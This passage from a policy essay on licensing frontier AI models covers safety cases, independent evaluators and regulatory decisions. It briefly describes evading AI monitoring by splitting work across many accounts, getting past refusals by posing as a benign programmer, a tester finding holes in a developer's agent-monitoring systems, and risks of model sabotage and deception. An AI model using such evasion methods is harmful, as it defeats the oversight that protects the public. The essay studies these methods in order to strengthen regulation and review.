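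Ball and Ramakrishnan's own solution is to regulate the company as a whole. In their sample wording, the law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past year, or plans to this year. Companies change more slowly than models, so legislators would rarely have to update the figure. Some of the danger has little to do with any one model. Thieves might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the security systems. A weak model with knowledge of dangerous biology might operate in combination with a strong model that lacks it. Ball and Ramakrishnan liken AI companies to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, rather than to drug makers, whose pills mostly stay as safe as they were when they left the factory.

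This is a strong argument for putting the company's security and management into the application, but a much weaker one against reviewing models. If a company has twenty models, the regulator can see from its research budget that the company deserves attention, but not which of the models to hold back.

A sensible law would use each of these triggers for a different purpose. Companies that met the research spending trigger would have to register with the regulator, report planned training runs, and run a short set of standard danger tests on every large model, whatever they expected to find. A training run planned to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP would require a full application. The regulator could also call in a smaller model for review if its test results matched those of a model that had needed approval. Companies would gain nothing by avoiding the tests, because the duty to run them would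 depend on research spending.

The European Commission can already designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the EU's threshold, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model shouldn't be classified that way. *Certified Safe* would also let the regulator call in models with new designs or models slightly below the threshold. The law should be just as clear about who it doesn't cover. New York's law excludes companies that only use, host or build on other people's models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

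Even this combination would miss a model that an unknown company built with a cheap new method, at least until somebody noticed it. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, taking into account two good tests for any trigger: whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

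### What goes into the application

The application begins with the intended use, because a model's risk depends heavily on who can use it and what it is connected to. A chatbot is a different proposal from a system with the same weights that has internet access and permission to run its own code.

The application next sets out threat models, which are specific accounts of who might cause harm with the model and by what steps. For example, a criminal group with ordinary programming skills might use Model A to find an unknown flaw in hospital software, write a program that exploits it, and lock the records of 200 hospitals. From this account, reviewers can see that they need to test whether Model A can find flaws, write working attacks, and move through a network without getting caught. A threat described only as "cyber misuse" would be too vague to test.

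Developers shouldn't be free to choose which threat models they cover, since they could leave out the awkward ones. The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June would require every large developer to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A fixed list like this also needs an open category for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

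For each threat, the developer forecasts how capable the model will be, preferably as a range of scores at set points in training. It also states its risk thresholds, which are the results that would require stronger safeguards or make the developer stop. Signatories to the EU's code have to do both. They must define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards each tier needs, and estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier any of their models has reached. The developer must write down its thresholds before it has the results.

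The evidence should include who did the testing and how much time they had, because a table of scores doesn't show either. Two engineers with three days before a launch will find less than a specialist team with two months. Belfield would have developers name their internal and external testers in advance and state how many weeks those testers will get, so that anyone can check afterwards whether they got that time. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote an example framework for an imaginary developer, with separate headings for qualified evaluation teams and adequate resources.

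The application needs to cover safeguards and security separately, because a filter on the developer's website does nothing once somebody has stolen the weights and is running them elsewhere. *Certified Safe* proposes rating data centres by the strongest attacker they can resist, from moderately skilled criminals to national intelligence agencies, and allowing the most capable models only in the best-protected ones. The public version of the application should leave out details that would help a thief.

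Lastly, the developer says what it will do if a forecast turns out to be wrong. The plan should start with pausing the run and reporting back, and should also cover how the developer will strengthen security, when it will send a new forecast and who can order the pause. The developer should decide all this in advance, because a company that has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a run is in a bad position to do so.

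Belfield argues that sharing this sort of information takes little work, because a company planning a huge training run already has it. That's surely true of dates, chips and budgets, but less true of the safety case, which most companies would have to write from scratch.

### A safety case for Model A

A safety case has three layers: a claim, an argument and evidence. The claim states exactly what is safe and under what conditions. The evidence is the test results, records and other facts. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and developers skip this layer most often. In a typical weak case, the developer reports that a model refused 99% of harmful requests and concludes that it is safe, without explaining why the remaining 1% doesn't matter.

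In the cyber misuse branch of Model A's case, the developer claims that offering the model through its website and paid connection for six months, with the stated safeguards, will not make a small criminal group significantly more likely to carry out a cyberattack that costs over $1 billion.

The easiest argument would be that Model A isn't good enough at hacking to help. For a frontier model this is no longer believable. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. So the developer has to argue that criminals can't get at the ability. It says they have three ways to try. They could get past the safeguards on an ordinary account, obtain the less restricted version that the developer gives to security firms, or steal the weights. The case then needs four supporting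 claims, with invented evidence here:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Model A refuses nearly all requests for help with a serious attack | Twenty outside hackers try for four weeks and find no method that works repeatedly | Somebody posts a working method online |
| Monitoring stops the attackers who get through | Staff hide 200 realistic attacks in normal traffic, and monitoring stops 184 of them within four hours | Attackers split the work between many accounts |
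| Only vetted security firms can use the less restricted version | Records of the checks and logs of each firm's use | A criminal steals a firm's password |
| Outsiders and ordinary employees can't copy the weights | A hired team tries to break in, both from outside and with an ordinary employee's access | An employee with wider access copies them |

The last column is there because it tells the regulator which news should make it reopen the case.

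A reviewer should look for flaws in the argument before checking the numbers. For example, the list of three routes is probably incomplete. A criminal can pretend to be a programmer looking for bugs in his own software and ask only for help that an honest programmer would also want. No single request looks like an attack, so the model has no obvious reason to refuse. The developer would have to add this route and explain how it watches for a suspicious pattern across many innocent-looking requests, or admit that it can't.

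The numbers can also mislead. Suppose the safeguards stop 95% of attempts and monitoring stops 92% of the rest. If the two work independently, only 0.4% of attempts succeed. But if both rely on the same software to recognise attacks, an attack that gets past one may well get past the other, and the true figure could be close to 5%. Even at 0.4%, a group that can make 250 separate attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the developer needs evidence about how quickly it can ban people who keep trying.

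The safety case is still useful, because it sets out the developer's reasoning in a form that lets an outsider find the missing route and the doubtful multiplication in an afternoon. Both could easily go unnoticed in a long document that only described the company's safety work.

### Turning a promise into a commitment

An application also contains promises about the future. A developer might write that it will monitor for cyber misuse and respond promptly. It could do almost anything afterwards and still claim to have kept its word. To turn this into something a regulator can enforce, the developer has to add five parts:

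| Part | Model A's commitment | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The share of hidden test attacks that monitoring stops | The developer counts whatever looks good |
| Threshold | At least 90% within four hours | Any result is a success |
| Date | Every month, starting 30 days after release | The test waits until there has been an attack |
| Responsible person | The head of safeguards, by name, signs each result | Each team blames another |
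| Consequence | After a result below 90%, the developer tells the regulator within 24 hours and stops public users from running code through Model A until it passes | A failed test changes nothing |

The consequence of a failed test is the hardest part to get a company to commit to, because it costs the company money. It should take effect automatically. If executives have to decide whether a failure is serious enough to switch off a popular feature, they will be under pressure from customers to keep it on.

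A developer can game even a commitment with all five parts. If the developer chooses the hidden attacks, it can choose easy ones, so an outsider should pick them. A weak monitoring system can also pass by luck. With 200 hidden attacks, a system that stops only 88% on average will still pass in more than one month in five. The commitment should fix the number of attacks and forbid the developer from rerunning a failed test to get a better result.

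Aviation rules are full of numbers like these, such as the ten minutes that emergency lights have to last. AI regulators can't set a number for every danger, because some dangers, such as a model deceiving its developer, have no test good enough to support one. For those dangers, the developer can at least commit to a procedure, such as giving a named outside team six weeks with the model and publishing whatever the team concludes.

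### How a current framework measures up

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July is a good comparison for this standard because it is long and detailed and describes its limits fairly openly.

Anthropic's policy does best on dates and responsible people. The company promises a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If a report relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and a separate trust must also approve it.

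Anthropic's policy defines the threshold for automated AI research quite precisely. The company will have reached it when its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or when AI progress runs at double its earlier pace for reasons that probably include AI doing the research. The threshold for basic chemical and biological weapons is less precise. It is whether a model can "significantly help" people with something like an undergraduate science degree, and two honest evaluators could disagree about that after seeing the same test results. The policy sets no capability threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic's own June framework would require every large developer to assess them.

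Consequences are the weakest part. The policy calls the goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap "not hard commitments". If the company's practice departs from what it described in a risk report, it can satisfy the policy by tracking the change and reporting it, usually in the next report. An outside firm checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were any good. And an outside review of a risk report is compulsory only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and also leaves out important information, both of which Anthropic largely judges for itself. (The trust can request a review at other times.)

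Anthropic argues that the field moves too fast to say in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. This is a fair reason for vagueness in a policy meant to cover every future model, but a much weaker one in an application for a single model, where the developer knows roughly what it is building and which tests exist. A regulator could accept a vague standing policy and still require numbers in each application.

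California and the EU both let developers set the standards they are judged by. California requires large developers to describe how they define thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside testers and protect their model weights, but lets them choose the thresholds. The EU's code goes further by asking developers to justify their criteria and describe who is responsible for what, and the Commission can object to the standards a developer sets.

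### Where self-assessment goes wrong

Anthropic says of its own industry that "self-assessment is not enough". A developer knows its model best but also has the most to lose from a bad result. It can usually avoid one without lying, by choosing the tests, leaving some out, or changing the threshold for passing.

*Choosing favourable tests.* In April 2025 Meta advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model with a second-place score on LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version Meta released ranked 32nd. In a safety test, where the developer wants a low score, it can get one by giving the model little time, no tools and a single attempt. Models improve so much with longer thinking that a ten-minute hacking test is poor evidence of what a criminal could do by running the model all weekend.

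A reader can spot this by comparing the test with the product. The report should name the exact version tested and state how much time, which tools and how many attempts the model was given. If it doesn't, or if the model had less time, fewer tools or fewer attempts than a paying customer gets, the score is probably too low. A reader can also check whether each listed threat model has a test.

The clearest figures on leaving out results come from medicine. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared 74 FDA-registered trials with what journals published about them. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when 51% had.

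AI developers sometimes release a model before publishing its safety report. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. California's legislators wrote in SB 53, which they passed that September, that not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently.

Turner could count the missing trials only because companies had registered them first. Similarly, if an AI developer's application lists every planned test, a reader of the final report can count the results and ask about any that are missing. Without such a list, the reader has only weaker signs of an omission, such as a test that appeared in the last model's report but not in this one, an average with no individual scores, or a blacked-out passage with no reason given. California bans materially misleading statements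 about catastrophic risk, which might cover a deliberate omission, but a prosecutor would first have to learn that the missing test exists. *Certified Safe* also warns that a company could report false data to get a quick approval. A list of tests won't catch that, so the regulator also needs the raw records and the power to repeat the test.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In December 2025 Anthropic praised California's new law because it would stop companies from letting such commitments be "abandoned quietly later" as models improved or competition grew. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its own commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by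 itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and firmly promises a delay only in cases such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors.

Anthropic did publish the new text, and it argued that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones may take the lead. That may be correct. (OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.) But the change shows how unreliable a voluntary threshold is when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic made its promise when dangerous models were some way off, then withdrew it as they came close. It has since published four more versions, one of which, in May, changed the threshold for advanced chemical and biological weapons, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026).

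A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold, since tests improve and some early thresholds were badly written. Readers should compare the date of the revision with the dates of the forecast and the test result. A threshold deserves a lot of suspicion if it changes between the two and ends up just above the model's score. So does a threshold that changes from a number to a phrase such as "strong argument". The EU's code requires a log of changes with reasons, and California gives companies 30 days to publish a justification, so the dates are often public.

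The regulator can remove most of the temptation to change thresholds by requiring that the thresholds in an application apply to that model until the decision. A developer that finds a better threshold can propose it for its next model.

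## Organising the independent review

Fixed thresholds and a list of planned tests make it harder for a developer to mislead the regulator, but someone outside the company still has to verify the application. The regulator needs reviewers both to check the developer's work and to test the model themselves.

### Checking the developer's work and testing the model afresh

Independent review is mostly careful reading. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible, and it gave METR unredacted drafts of its report to test the argument. METR presented its assessment in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), adding that its practices at the time wouldn't hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

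A reviewer who knows the subject can find many problems in a developer's report without using the model. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report on automated AI research didn't adequately support its own conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited earlier research showing that people answer such surveys unreliably.

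A reviewer who only reads the developer's evidence is unlikely to discover an ability that the developer never looked for. New tests can reveal one if they are hard enough, but in 2026 they were often too easy. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

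In its review of Mythos 5.1 three months later, METR (2026) relied primarily on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR's own tests only supplemented this. An "independent evaluation" can therefore depend mostly on the developer's numbers, so a regulator should ask who supplied each number.

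Model A shows why the difference matters, again with invented figures. Its developer reports that monitoring stopped 184 of 200 hidden attacks within four hours. The reviewers run the same 200 attacks again and monitoring stops 182, so the developer counted honestly. The reviewers then write 200 new attacks that each split the work between many accounts, and monitoring stops only 118. The application's figures were all correct, but its claim that monitoring stops the attackers who get past the model's refusals was wrong.

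### Who can do the review

A regulator has five main options.

| Reviewer | Independence | Access | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing expert committee | High, if members have no stake in the industry | Documents and presentations, rarely the model | Tied to meeting dates | Low, since members work part-time |
| Board formed for one model | High at first, lower once members have helped write the plan | Documents and results from training onwards | Slow to set up, quick afterwards | Moderate |
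| Government testing institute | High towards developers, lower towards ministers | Whatever the law or the developer allows, plus secret intelligence | Quick, if staff are free | High, with or without models to test |
| Licensed private evaluators | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Whatever the licence rules require | Quick, since several can work at once | High for each model |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | Hardest to maintain | The best: training, records and staff | Quickest, since they already know the company | High for each company |

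The main advantage of a standing committee is consistency, because the same people review Model A and its competitors. But a committee of professors that meets for two days can't find out whether a model can break into a hospital's computer systems. *Certified Safe* instead proposes a separate board for each model, which could include a virologist if the model is likely to be good at biology. Board members would follow the model through training, so they would know it well by the time the results arrived. The drawback is that Model A's board might accept evidence that another model's board had rejected a month earlier.

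Government testers are the natural choice when a test needs classified knowledge, for instance about weapons. They also need funding before they can start testing. The British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute.

These options work best together. Private evaluators and government testers could examine the model, while a small standing committee compares their opinions across developers and hears disputes. Embedded evaluators are particularly useful for reviewing how a developer uses its model internally, which outsiders otherwise learn about only from the developer. They shouldn't be the only reviewers, because people who share an office with a company's engineers will find it harder to tell the regulator that the engineers are wrong.

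### From appointment to written opinion

The regulator should appoint Model A's reviewers when the developer applies to train it, months before the model is finished. The reviewers can then prepare tests during training instead of spending the first week of the review writing them. One person should lead the team and be accountable for its opinion.

The next step is to check evaluators for conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists reasonable basic rules, including that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. A regulator should also ask about recent jobs, job offers, family ties, and work for competitors, since a competitor's consultant may have reasons to be too strict.

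Friendships are harder to deal with. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. But applying the same rule to AI would exclude a large share of the people who know how to test a frontier model. A workable compromise would bar anyone with a financial interest, keep reviewers away from companies where they have close friends or recently worked, and publish the remaining ties.

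The regulator then gives the developer a written list of what it must give reviewers and by when. Reviewers should record every request the developer refuses or answers late, because the regulator can learn as much from a missing log as from a bad score.

Once the reviewers have access, they should repeat the developer's tests on which the safety case depends most, plus a few chosen at random, since they can't repeat them all. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, warned in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare and that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). At a minimum, the developer should keep the exact version of the model it tested.

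Reviewers should keep their new tests secret until they run them, so that nobody can train the model to pass them. They should also test the whole product, because better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, as Solaiman noted.

The opinion should mark each claim in the safety case as supported, unsupported or impossible to judge with the access given. Each reviewer should write down a view before the team discusses the case, since people tend to move towards the first confident speaker's view. Anyone who still disagrees at the end should write a signed dissent, and the opinion should include it in full. If four reviewers think Model A's weights are secure but the team's only security specialist disagrees, the specialist's objection is more useful to the regulator than the vote count.

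The developer should see a draft so that it can correct facts and mark secrets, but its comments belong in a separate document. METR's summary of its Mythos 5.1 evaluation appeared in Anthropic's report on the model, after Anthropic could edit the text and METR had approved the result. That process is acceptable for a voluntary review, but not for one that a regulator will use as evidence in a decision.

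### How much access and time evaluators get

The EU's code of practice says that 20 business days is enough for most external evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compared this with the time companies gave evaluators. Outside evaluators had about a week with each of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's 10 business days with Mythos 5.1 were an improvement, but still half the EU figure.

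Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that fail. They use ready-made tools to find obvious weaknesses. This is a problem for a safety case, because the developer has probably used the same tools and fixed what they revealed.

The paper also sorts access to the model into three levels. Black-box access lets evaluators only question the model and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. Grey-box access also gives them a limited view of the model's internals and lets them train it further on their own data. White-box access lets them examine and change all of the model's internal calculations.

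A small example shows what an evaluator gains from the middle level. Suppose Model A gives a full answer to a dangerous question once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer, while a large public will see it regularly. If the developer also shares the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token, the evaluator can take a known dangerous answer, multiply the probabilities of its tokens, and calculate how likely the model is to write it. (This covers only one wording of the answer, so the true danger is higher.)

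Further training can bring out abilities that normally stay hidden, and a thief with the weights would do something similar. Charnock and colleagues also cite work in which evaluators who altered a model's internal state found dangerous behaviour that questions and answers had missed. Even evaluators with only black-box access benefit greatly from a version without refusal training, because they can otherwise mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

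Access to the company's systems can matter as much as access to the model. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A reviewer who could only question Claude as an ordinary user could not have found them.

Developers' main objection is security. An evaluator can use token probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and notes on how to defeat a safeguard would be valuable to criminals. Attackers also target evaluators. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers got nothing sensitive but calls both incidents near-misses.

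These concerns justify controlling how evaluators get access, but are weak reasons to refuse it. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the weights on the developer's servers, using accounts that expire, logging everything evaluators do, and doing the most sensitive work on the developer's premises. Evaluators can also limit what their own staff know. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename.

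Supervising the review takes up staff time, but this is a small expense for a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training. If the model changes during a 20-day review, reviewers can repeat a short set of tests on the final version.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. On 15 October the company announced that it had begun doing this with METR. Six METR employees got company equipment, desks and access to internal tools comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, EconoTimes reported. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can make them redact material in categories fixed in advance, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

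These terms were a clear improvement. For a review that came out on 20 October but began under the old terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked publication. (It didn't, and it redacted nothing.)

On 5 November, METR published a much deeper assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a kind of finding that a company is badly placed to make about itself.

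The public can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, and it listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it a greater loss that other experts can't examine it.

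More access led to more redaction in this case because METR had seen more secrets. An approval system can solve this simply by sending the full text to the regulator and publishing the redacted version.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison holds for access but not for authority, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any power METR has over it. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job. Evaluators without power can still be useful if the company would be embarrassed to expel them.

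Anthropic has also partnered with Accenture, a consulting firm, to test models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators.

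OpenAI has moved more cautiously. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements it signed with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research, one of the four, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the project but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. He seems right, because each team's access depends on what its own assessment needs, while an employee can come across a problem that nobody planned to assess.

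### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Suppose five honest evaluators differ in strictness, with the strictest approving half of all borderline models and the most lenient approving nine in ten. Developers that can choose their evaluator will soon learn which ones are more lenient. The most lenient will end up with most of the work, even if nobody lies or takes a bribe, and the others will notice that leniency attracts developers.

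There is good experimental evidence from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people recheck some readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

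The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. It also involved measurements that someone could repeat with the same instrument, while reviewers of AI models often have to judge an argument. Even so, it is a reason to be wary of letting developers choose their own reviewers.

AI companies now mostly choose their own reviewers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays its reviewer, Accenture, directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic says that pooled or government money would be better but that no such system exists yet. METR relies on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, although it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Donations work for this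 one respected non-profit, but it would be unwise to make a legally required review depend on them, since donors can lose interest.

Licensing, which the FRONTIER Act would require for its verifiers, lets the regulator exclude incompetent evaluators and punish careless ones. But a licence only sets a minimum standard, and developers can still look for the most lenient licensed firm. Strict licensing requirements could also leave two or three firms with all the work, and the regulator would then hesitate to suspend any of them.

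*Assignment by the regulator* is the most important remedy because it removes the developer's choice of reviewer. Developers would reasonably worry that the reviewers won't understand their systems, or that officials with a grudge will pick hostile ones. The regulator could draw names at random from a list of qualified evaluators and let the developer object to one for a stated reason, such as a link to a competitor. Random assignment also makes it harder for officials to reward a friendly company with a lenient review.

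*Pooled fees* break the direct link between a developer's payment and the result of its own review. Every developer pays into a fund, perhaps in proportion to its training compute, and the regulator pays the evaluators from it. The industry can still lobby to keep the fund small. Careful developers may also complain about paying for the long reviews that careless ones need, and a surcharge when a developer's poor paperwork causes extra work would help with this. Paying evaluators a flat fee would encourage them to finish quickly, so it would help to pay them for time worked and recheck a sample of their reviews.

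If a regulator only pooled the fees, a developer could still choose a lenient reviewer and have the shared fund pay for it. The regulator should therefore introduce licensing and random assignment first.

### How often the drug regulator follows its experts

The FDA asks committees of outside experts to vote on some difficult applications. The votes aren't binding, but *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval et al., 2023) found that the FDA's actions matched 88% of the studied votes from 2010 to 2021. The FDA approved 97% of the new drugs that committees favoured, but turned down only 67% of those they opposed.

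Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found less agreement, 78%, in a study of 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015, including some on medical devices. They also found that the FDA was stricter than its committee in three quarters of the disagreements, whereas Daval's figures suggest that it was more often more permissive. The studies covered different products and decisions, which may explain part of the difference. Neither is a sound basis for concluding that officials are naturally more cautious than experts.

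The best-known disagreement concerned aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020, ten of eleven committee members voted that a key trial didn't provide primary evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on a different ground, that it removed plaques from the brain. Three committee members resigned, and in 2024 the manufacturer announced it was discontinuing the drug.

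An AI regulator should expect to overrule its reviewers sometimes, because otherwise the reviewers would be making the decision without being accountable for it. But the aducanumab case suggests that if officials want to approve a model on an argument the reviewers haven't seen, they should send the reviewers that argument first.

Daval and colleagues also found that the FDA sought advice from its drug committees less often, holding 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. An agency can avoid awkward advice by not requesting it, so an AI law should make independent review compulsory for every full application.

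### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that Boeing had added to the design repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Investigators then asked how the aircraft had passed its safety review.

American law allows the FAA to delegate much of its checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. The Transportation Department's inspector general (2020) found that the FAA had delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing early in the project. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing had meanwhile made the plane's new software considerably more powerful, and key FAA staff didn't know about the change.

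*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by a committee of the House of Representatives, cites a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, in which 39% of respondents reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, a delay that Boeing had judged potentially catastrophic. It found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the pilot's slow response.

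Delegation has a good record as well. *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that only two people had died in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure excludes both 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad, and predates a collision near Washington that killed 67 people in January 2025. Delegation probably works well for familiar parts with detailed standards. It failed on the 737 MAX because the manufacturer had underestimated the dangers of a new feature, and a frontier model consists largely of new features.

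METR's staff at Anthropic are in a better position than Boeing's representatives, since Anthropic doesn't employ or pay them. Accenture's position is closer to that of Boeing's representatives. An AI regulator can reduce the danger by listing the checks that nobody may delegate, starting with those for new abilities. It can also require the developer to tell both the regulator and the on-site evaluators about any material change.

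### When the reviewers and the developer disagree

Model A's developer accepts that monitoring stopped only 118 of the reviewers' 200 attacks. It argues that the attacks were unrealistic, because each used 30 accounts and no small criminal group could get that many past its identity checks. The reviewers think such a group could buy the accounts.

The regulator should require the developer and the reviewers to write down the narrowest question that divides them, rather than seek a compromise between their positions. Here, the question is whether outsiders can obtain 30 working accounts. The regulator can then give a hired team two weeks to try. Both sides should agree beforehand on what counts as success, or they will end up arguing about the result. If the team succeeds, the developer has to improve its monitoring or limit what Model A can do. If the team fails, the reviewers should revise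 their opinion.

Some disputes are about what the evidence means, and another test won't settle them. A second reviewer can help, especially one who sees the evidence before reading anyone else's conclusions. If the question is still open when the decision is due, the regulator should assume the less favourable answer, because an approval system requires the developer to show that the model is safe. Other disputes are about how much risk the model's benefits justify. The regulator has to decide those, because the reviewers' expertise gives them no special right to do so.

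In May, METR found Anthropic's argument inadequate, though the conclusion could still have been true. A regulator should ask for a better argument even if it believes the conclusion, because the developer will probably reuse the same argument for a more dangerous model. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that risk was low but thought the models might have crossed an early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to prompt extra care while there is still time, so it should take effect once a model has plausibly crossed it.

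Reviewers can be wrong too, and they have reason to be overcautious, since the public will blame them for a disaster but rarely for a delay. The regulator should therefore record each dispute and compare it with what happens later. If it overrules its reviewers, it should publish their opinion, including any dissent, next to its own reasons.

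## Making the decision and attaching conditions

Reviewers can agree that a safety case has a gap but disagree about whether the gap should keep the model off the market. At present, the developer's executives usually decide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy that left the final decision on deployment to its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. In an approval system, an official who gains nothing from the model's sales makes the decision and gives written reasons.

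### Five decisions and the reasons each needs

| Decision | When it fits | What the written reasons should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The evidence supports every important claim in the safety case | The evidence for each claim, and an answer to each doubt the reviewers raised |
| Approve with conditions | The model is acceptably safe only within certain limits | The risk that each condition lowers, and what would justify lifting it |
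| Ask for more evidence | A feasible test could settle a doubtful claim | The question, the test and the result that would be good enough |
| Suspend | New evidence undermines an existing approval | The claim in doubt, the new evidence and what the developer must show to resume |
| Refuse | The developer hasn't shown acceptable safety, and no condition or quick test would fix that | The claims that failed, and the changes that could make a new application succeed |

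Regulators need to give reasons for approvals as well as refusals. If somebody discovers a new way to defeat monitoring software, for example, regulators have to know which approvals depended on that software.

The power to request more evidence is the easiest one for officials to abuse, because an official who doesn't want to decide can keep asking. This is much harder if officials state in advance which result would be good enough.

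A refusal often leads to a narrower application. In *Certified Safe*, a developer whose model fails a requirement can change either the model or the planned use. Salvador expects developers to prefer changing the use, because they would have to repeat a large sample of the tests after any retraining. Model A's developer might remove the ability to run code from the public version and keep it for vetted security firms.

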